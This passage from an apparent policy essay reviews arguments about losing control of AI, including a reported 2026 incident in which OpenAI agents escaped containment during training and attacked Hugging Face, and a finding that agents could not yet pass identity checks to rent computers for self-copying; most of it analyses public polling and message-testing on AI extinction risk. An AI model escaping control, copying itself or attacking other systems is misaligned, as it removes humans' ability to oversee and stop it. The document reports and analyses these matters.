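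Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI with sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, in an environment that gives it the opportunity. They found that systems lacked the necessary capabilities. For example, agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves.

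This finding was about the systems of 2025. The same experts wrote that the relevant abilities were improving and that controlling future systems might take a lot of preparation. Some of their evidence, especially on long tasks, is already out of date. In September, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it all "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

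The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's agents could break into another company's systems but could not prevent people from stopping them. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

Some developers also judge that their present models pose little risk. Hubinger thinks so, but he also gives a high estimate of the danger over the next decade. A developer can consistently hold both views, judging a present model too weak to take over while not knowing how to control one that is strong enough. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complains that companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions".

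Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that society can handle AI by familiar means. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals, regulation makes adoption slower still.

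Like Kraus, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. An AI might be very clever but have little access to money or machinery, and people can decide how much access to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI having the right goals. Businesses would also want to keep control, because unreliable AI costs them money. This is a version of the oversight story, in which slow adoption gives people time to get the oversight right.

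Some evidence suggests that AI adoption is slow. Bengio and colleagues cite American figures showing that AI use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and early studies found no effect on overall employment. But Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet.

A more serious problem is that slow adoption protects people only from AI that can't do harm until customers adopt it. OpenAI's agents broke out during training and testing. AI companies can also use new systems in their own research immediately, without waiting for others to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better use of ordinary security measures would have made the incident much less likely. But their view holds in the long run only if those measures keep working against systems far better than people at finding weaknesses,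 and nobody has shown that they will.

None of the four survival stories is secure yet. AI progress has not levelled off, there is no international ban, alignment is unsolved, and a leading AI company failed to contain its own agents in 2026.

### Whether safer AI could lead to a worse disaster

Safety work is supposed to make one of these stories come true. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that it might instead make things worse. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. Nobody should give it to her, because it would let her climb higher, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

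The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen, which the three philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

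Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people if it happened this year, and ten times as many for each year of delay. A safety measure that postpones the failure from next year to four years from now would raise the death toll from 100,000 to 100 million. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve so much faster than danger that no serious failure ever happens. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety, unlike harm, requires precision, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the wall. Even a good chance of permanent safety may not be enough. If the measure in the example had a 90% chance of preventing any failure, and otherwise led to 100 million deaths, the expected death toll would still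 be 10 million.

But both versions of the example count only the first failure. The authors consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, they should, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the larger one on the town. Similarly, letting AI fail early saves lives only if the early failure prevents later ones. If companies carry on afterwards, the early deaths add to the later ones.

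Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept the point about the village, but say that AI is less predictable. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and making AI seem safe could attract money that brings the final disaster closer. But they doubt that people would learn enough from early failures to prevent later ones. This doubt weakens their case, because an early failure is not worth allowing if people learn little from it. OpenAI's incident killed nobody, which puts it far below their threshold, but it is discouraging that it led only to short pauses.

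Another reply is to reduce the damage a failure would do. With handles fixed to the rock, the climber could go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. The authors admit that this might be a very good idea. Their argument is therefore strongest against safety work that resembles chalk, such as training that makes a model pleasant enough to sell but no less dangerous if it fails. It is much weaker against isolating models from the internet or limiting what they can control.

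*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, describes a scenario in which preventing an accident also prevents a ban. In 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can evade the same protection kills everyone. The paper suggests that safety researchers should also work on "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban. It doesn't conclude that people should have let the city be destroyed. A near miss might be enough, so people could save the city and then use the evidence of how close it came to destruction to argue for a ban.

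## What the public believes about AI and extinction

An elected government is more likely to restrict AI if voters demand it. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters, and 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

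News reports about such polls often confuse awareness, belief, perceived likelihood, worry and priority. A person may have heard that AI could cause extinction without believing it, or may think it possible but very unlikely. Someone who thinks it likely may not worry, perhaps because they expect it long after their own death, while another person may worry a great deal about a 2% chance. A person who does worry may still care more about the cost of living.

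### Belief and salience

Salience is how important people find an issue compared with others, which is separate from what they believe about it. Politicians pay attention to it because many opinions never affect how anyone votes. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters want strict limits on AI and 40 don't, but only two of the 60 would change their vote over it, while eight of the 40 would. A candidate who sides with the majority would gain two votes and lose eight.

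In The Argument's poll, voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. This leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of all other voters who ranked AI as a top issue. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be a little wider or narrower. Most voters who ranked AI as a top issue didn't think extinction was likely, and presumably had other worries, such as jobs.

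The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. They could name only two issues, so someone who put AI third would look the same as someone who never thinks about it. Some may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe that no politician would do anything about it. Others may have agreed that extinction was likely without having thought about it before.

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned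 the ruling. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI an important issue to voters. The poll came before Coxon's resignation and the other warnings of September 2026, so the 6% may already be out of date.

### Having heard of the danger, and thinking it possible

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, while only 4% had come across nothing. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 55% of 1,128 adult citizens thought they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. Both questions were about AI in general, so they don't measure how many people have come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

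When pollsters raise the possibility, few people rule it out. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023, 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. In September 2026, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and 22% thought the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was very small or zero (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

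### How likely people think it is

The same Politico poll led to the headline that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The total of 63% includes people with very different views. Nobody knows what "moderate" meant to those who chose it, and some may have meant a chance of 5% or less.

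Other pollsters have asked how likely extinction from AI is. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how likely it was within two different time limits. Android Central reports that a Yahoo and YouGov poll asked about the statement "AI will destroy humanity".

| Poll of Americans | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
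| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | likely | 27% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | "significant" or "almost certain" risk | 37% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | at least somewhat likely | 44% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, in Android Central | at least somewhat likely | 53% |

The polls differ in date and sample, but much of the variation probably comes from the wording. "Somewhat likely" is mild enough that people who think the chance is well below half may choose it. A ten-year time limit excludes anyone who expects the catastrophe later. It would be misleading to quote the 53% as the share of Americans who expect to die because of AI, or the 9% as the share who take the danger seriously.

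Asking for a number avoids the vague words, but the typical answer then depends on how it is measured. In a different survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The median was three times that in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, although the two surveys asked different questions.

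### Being worried

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", the highest recent figure. This included 38% who were very concerned. Six months earlier, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were concerned, including 18% who were very concerned.

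Some of the increase may be real, because the September warnings came between the two polls, but the questions also differed. Something can threaten human survival without ending the human race, and "could potentially" is easier to agree with than "will". YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, about 54% were concerned, so the "not sure" option could account for about a third of the gap.

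The question "How concerned are you?" is also ambiguous. Some people answer according to how likely they think the outcome is, and others according to how bad it would be. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-thousand chance can reasonably say they are very concerned about it. People can also think an outcome is likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

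The figure is much lower when people are asked how much they worry. In Rethink Priorities' survey that month, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, 46% of people were at least somewhat concerned. Many of them were probably giving a view on a possibility the pollster had just mentioned, and did not spend much time worrying about it.

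More people can report concern about human extinction when a poll names a specific cause. Early in its April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. AI Impacts found a similar pattern among AI researchers. The effect is not always large. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, and 45% were concerned when YouGov named AI a few weeks later.

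Critics of YouGov's first poll on extinction from AI suspected that its earlier questions had frightened people, since one quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later. This one asked about extinction before asking about a pause in AI development, let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other dangers. Again, 46% said they were "concerned". This is good evidence that the earlier questions had little effect on that figure, though "concerned" remains ambiguous.

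When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents concerned them more, 52% chose misuse by people and 33% chose autonomous agents. Because the question made people choose, the 33% may not include everyone who fears autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Those who chose misuse may also fear extinction, since misuse could also cause it.

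Americans also worry far more about several other harms from AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

### The American trend

Since 2023, YouGov has asked the same question about whether people are concerned that AI could end the human race. In its first survey, of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November and 36% in late 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% by spring 2026.

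Most of these samples have a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least five or six points. The fall to 36% and the later recovery were both large enough, but the difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026 was not. After three years in which AI improved greatly and companies spent heavily to promote it, about as many Americans were concerned about extinction as at the start. Concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

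General unease about AI followed a different trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and most of the rest felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and then stayed between 50% and 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). That share barely changed in 2024, when YouGov's figure for extinction was falling, so a poll about AI in daily life is a poor substitute for one about extinction.

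In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Some of this age gap had little to do with AI, since young adults were also more than twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction in general. 30% of them thought extinction was at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group.

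### Lists and unprompted answers

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without suggesting AI as an answer. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25%.

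YouGov had earlier shown British people a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. About 17% picked robots or AI, nearly twice as many as named it unprompted. The list did not raise the share for every cause, since only 38% picked climate change from it. Rethink Priorities points out that people chose about two items on average from the list but nearly always typed in three when there was no list, which would lower the list's figures. This makes the higher figure for AI more surprising. People may find the danger plausible when someone mentions it but not think of it themselves. Or they may think of it but feel silly typing it, and seeing it on a list reassures them.

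Asking people to choose from a list can also understate how many believe in a danger. Suppose a woman thinks nuclear war has a 30% chance of ending humanity, climate change 20%, a pandemic 15% and AI 10%. She takes AI quite seriously, but if she can choose only three causes, she won't choose it. This helps explain why 43% of Americans told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 16% picked robots or AI from YouGov's list in August, when 55% picked nuclear war.

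The unprompted answers are the better measure of what is already on people's minds, but they are less useful for measuring belief, because nobody lists every danger they would accept if someone named it. The gap between 9% and the much higher figures for concern suggests that a campaign needs to remind many people of the danger more than it needs to convince them that it exists.

### Outside the United States and Britain

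The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked a similar open question in the Netherlands and the United States. Rethink Priorities reports that 11% of Dutch respondents named AI among their top three possible causes of extinction by 2100, compared with 7% of Americans. Unprompted mentions of AI therefore seem uncommon in all three countries.

There is much less evidence about what people in the rest of the world believe about extinction from AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys mainly from North America and Europe. The researchers warn against applying the findings elsewhere, and note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. An effective treaty would need to include China, so it would be useful to know whether the Chinese public also thinks AI could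 end humanity.

People can be optimistic about AI in general and use it often, yet still fear where it is going. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Dreksler and colleagues say that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

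### Whether to slow AI or stop it

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so (Bull, 2026). An earlier YouGov poll for *The Economist*, which ended on 1 June, found that 65% thought AI was moving too fast, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it too slow (YouGov, 2026). Majorities of Democrats and Republicans agreed that it was too fast. But people can think this without fearing extinction. They may be worried about jobs, for example. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

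Support for stopping depends on whether people can choose to slow down instead. The two main positions in Politico's poll were that AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and that development should continue because more advanced AI could bring great benefits. Respondents favored the pause by 48% to 31%. Among people who voted in 2024, 58% of Kamala Harris's voters supported it, as did 44% of those who voted for Trump, who has dismissed the warnings.

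Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to carry on would probably prefer something milder. A campaigner could accurately quote Politico's figures as support for halting AI, and an opponent could accurately quote Quinnipiac's as evidence that only a minority wants a halt. But Quinnipiac's question gives a better idea of what people want because it includes the option of slowing down.

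Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. These were separate questions, and many people must have agreed with both. An advocacy group has an interest in high numbers, so these results are best read alongside polls from organizations that aren't campaigning on the issue.

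The wording of the arguments may matter less than the choice of options. In April 2023, YouGov randomly divided its respondents into three groups and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% in the group shown no arguments, 61% in the group shown the fears quoted from the open letter, and 60% in the group shown both those fears and the critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

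Americans agree more about safety rules than about how fast AI should develop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most respondents (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Still, about half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

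The 30% who wanted to stop in Quinnipiac's poll chose a position close to the halt MIRI proposes. But the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" doesn't specify who would do the evaluating. A company could say it already evaluates its models before release, while Yudkowsky and Soares would say nobody yet knows how to evaluate a superintelligence, so the same answer could mean a delay of weeks or decades.

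## What experiments show about changing people's minds

Polls measure what people believe about extinction from AI, but it takes experiments to find out what changes those beliefs. Researchers give people an article, a video or a talk and see whether their answers change. People are usually more worried afterward, at least for a few minutes.

Many of these studies have no control group of similar people who answer the same questions without getting the message. People's answers can also change because they guess what the researchers hope to hear or think harder the second time. Suppose the average estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 16% among people who read an article, and from 10% to 13% among people who only answer twice. The article then accounts for only three of the six percentage points, but without the second group, researchers would attribute all six to it.

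### Asking people before and after

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of the earliest tests, a set of ten surveys from spring 2023 of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

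Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Afterwards, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it, but this figure doesn't account for anyone who moved it down. The study had no control group and didn't check how long the effect lasted. More of the participants were probably hearing the argument for the first time than would be if the study were run today.

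*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a more recent example, a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from academics and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the same survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

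Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. They chose from ranges such as 40–60%, and the study used the midpoint of each range. A small change of mind could go unrecorded, or count as a jump of 10 to 20 points if it moved someone into the next range.

| How much people said they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
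|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups gave similar estimates on arrival, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved more. The newcomers were hearing many of the arguments for the first time, while the experts had presumably already taken them into account, so the experts' failure to move up is weak evidence that the arguments are bad. The 20% who moved down were only two people.

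The event is weak evidence of how the general public would react, because the audience had chosen to come and was already worried. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the effect measured among those who stayed is too large. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, the book's co-author, is also one of the study's two authors.

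An experiment at New York University reached a less committed audience. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. They paid Americans to read several pages about AI and answer questions before and after. Four groups read fairly neutral articles. A fifth, the "Doomsday" group, read articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers included to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. After they excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

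The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A larger factor means stronger evidence of a change, not necessarily a larger change.

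The result on whether humans could lose control of AI, which matters most for extinction, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, always in the same order, so a difference between the questions could have hidden a real change. The result on safety testing has the same weakness. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because the question was identical both times. But the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, although the readers of the neutral articles could have served as a control group.

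The researchers ran a properly randomised test of their main question, whether describing AI in human-like terms affects readers. For example, one version of an article said that nobody understands how AI models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind them. When the researchers combined the results for chatbots and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures. People who dislike human-like descriptions of AI may still have good reasons to avoid them, but the wording of a single article seems to matter less than its content.

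The most dramatic figure comes from one of the weakest studies. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. After reading for an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned. A bigger problem than the sample is that Wilson asked people only afterwards whether the text had affected them. Someone who has just read a worrying article can easily say yes without having changed their mind.

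### Counterarguments, experts and real incidents

People seem to change their minds less when researchers ask them for a probability. AI Impacts ran what it called a "casual little survey" of Americans, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3%. Counting only the people who raised their estimates would overstate how persuasive the arguments were.

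In an earlier round of 40 people, by contrast, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts thinks this was because it had listed counterarguments under each argument, since estimates rose overall in the rounds without them. A message that works on its own may therefore fail in a public debate, where opponents can reply. At Harvard, estimates rose even though the audience heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

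In a survey reported by AI Impacts, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were the most effective at raising people's estimates of the risk. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents were less effective, and the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. AI Impacts found that last result somewhat surprising because campaigners use the appeal constantly. The survey was informal and divided its participants among many arguments, so the exact ranking could easily change in a larger test.

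The research firm Engagious got a similar result about experts in the summer of 2026, when it played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

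In August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had seemed like speculation to people in July, but now it seemed plausible. Several compared the attack to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

People have good reason to find a real event more convincing than the opinions of executives selling the technology. But this wasn't a controlled comparison. Nobody heard the old script in August, and the new one also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure, and the groups' reactions can't show how common such reactions would be among all Americans.

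People's reasons for rejecting the danger help explain why an incident might change their minds. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In its sample, 31% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction and 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet. About 9% trusted that people would stay in control, and only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

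News of AI agents attacking a company directly contradicts the belief that AI can do only what its programmers tell it to. It may also sway people who think the danger is far away. But someone who worries more about climate change could hear the news and still think climate change is more urgent. Some of those who objected to the comparison with nuclear war might support action on AI anyway. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, and that a warning of "extinction" might be less believable than a more general warning of severe harm. Its survey couldn't test either idea because everyone read the same statement.

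Simply telling people that powerful AI is near may not help much. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth got no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that support for policies such as retraining hardly changed. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date easier to believe. The experiment was about work, and people might react differently to being told that extinction is near, but the result gives reason to doubt that a shorter deadline always makes a warning more effective.

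Tabi Ward led an experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI. Some stories followed one victim, and others used statistics to describe how widespread the problem was. Every story raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling was an invented story about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

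This is awkward for people who want to warn about extinction, which has no past victims and would kill everyone. They could write about one imaginary person, as Ward's team did, but a vivid story can raise concern about an unlikely danger as easily as a likely one. The experiment measured only how worried people became, not whether they judged the risk more accurately.

### Extinction, or jobs and children

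Advocates who fear extinction disagree about whether to mention it. Some think people respond better to harms they can picture in their own lives. The test they cite most comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed closely by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

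The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to find out which of the 18 messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole survey. A simple way to score it is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would score:

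(1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2

A message that people picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which is useful because many people would rate every message highly if asked to rate each one. But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some themes would finish first and others last even if all 18 messages worked well or none did.

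MaxDiff also can't show whether a message changes anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Suppose that out of 100 people, a message about extinction would persuade ten to sign a petition and a message about jobs would persuade five. The jobs message could still score much higher if most of the other people found it easier to relate to. People may also choose a message because they already agree with it, so it would do little to change their minds. In AI Impacts' first round, many people said the argument for the risk was fairly compelling but lowered their estimate of the risk.

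The results only partly support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that concrete, immediate harms work better than abstract or distant ones. Messages about catastrophe from weapons of mass destruction did better on average than those about everyday concerns like inequality or mental health. One unpopular message, a purported quote from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can make a theme look weak.

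Extinction ranked more consistently, coming last or second to last in most groups, although 18–24-year-olds put it fourth out of six. The researchers attribute its low ranking partly to a reluctance to think about death, but they did not test this. Their survey is good evidence that an advocate who can send only one message, and wants people to find it relevant, would do better with jobs or children than with extinction. But the foundation ran the survey nearly a year before the public warnings of September 2026, and people might choose differently now.

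The most popular message may not produce the most political pressure. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children's safety might be more useful to a campaign, since parents can't protect their children from a badly designed product by working harder, and the three messages about children scored about equally well.

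Engagious tried a script that combined both kinds of harm, beginning with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe. The firm considers this order effective with both conservatives and liberals, but it didn't compare the script with one that began with extinction, so the order may not have mattered.

The July groups supported safety rules such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only such rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. Winning support for a worldwide halt without that argument would probably be harder, because people who worry only about jobs could choose other remedies, such as retraining or higher taxes on AI companies.

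Political campaigns also test messages to see whether they win votes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and reports that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. This result doesn't show whether people came to see AI as more dangerous. One example message says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing.

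*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that research on AI and employment doesn't support anything close to that figure, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The criticism applies to message testing in general, whatever the right forecast is. A false message can beat a true one, and the test wouldn't show that it was false. Someone who exaggerates the probability of extinction might do well in a test but lose people's trust later.

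### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about extinction even when they work, because they think people will pay less attention to harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears about AI are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Other critics add that AI companies benefit if people discuss imaginary future systems instead of bias or misinformation in the ones on sale.

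Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to a control group that saw no headlines or to groups that saw five, each with a short introduction, on one of three topics: extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for *The New York Times*.

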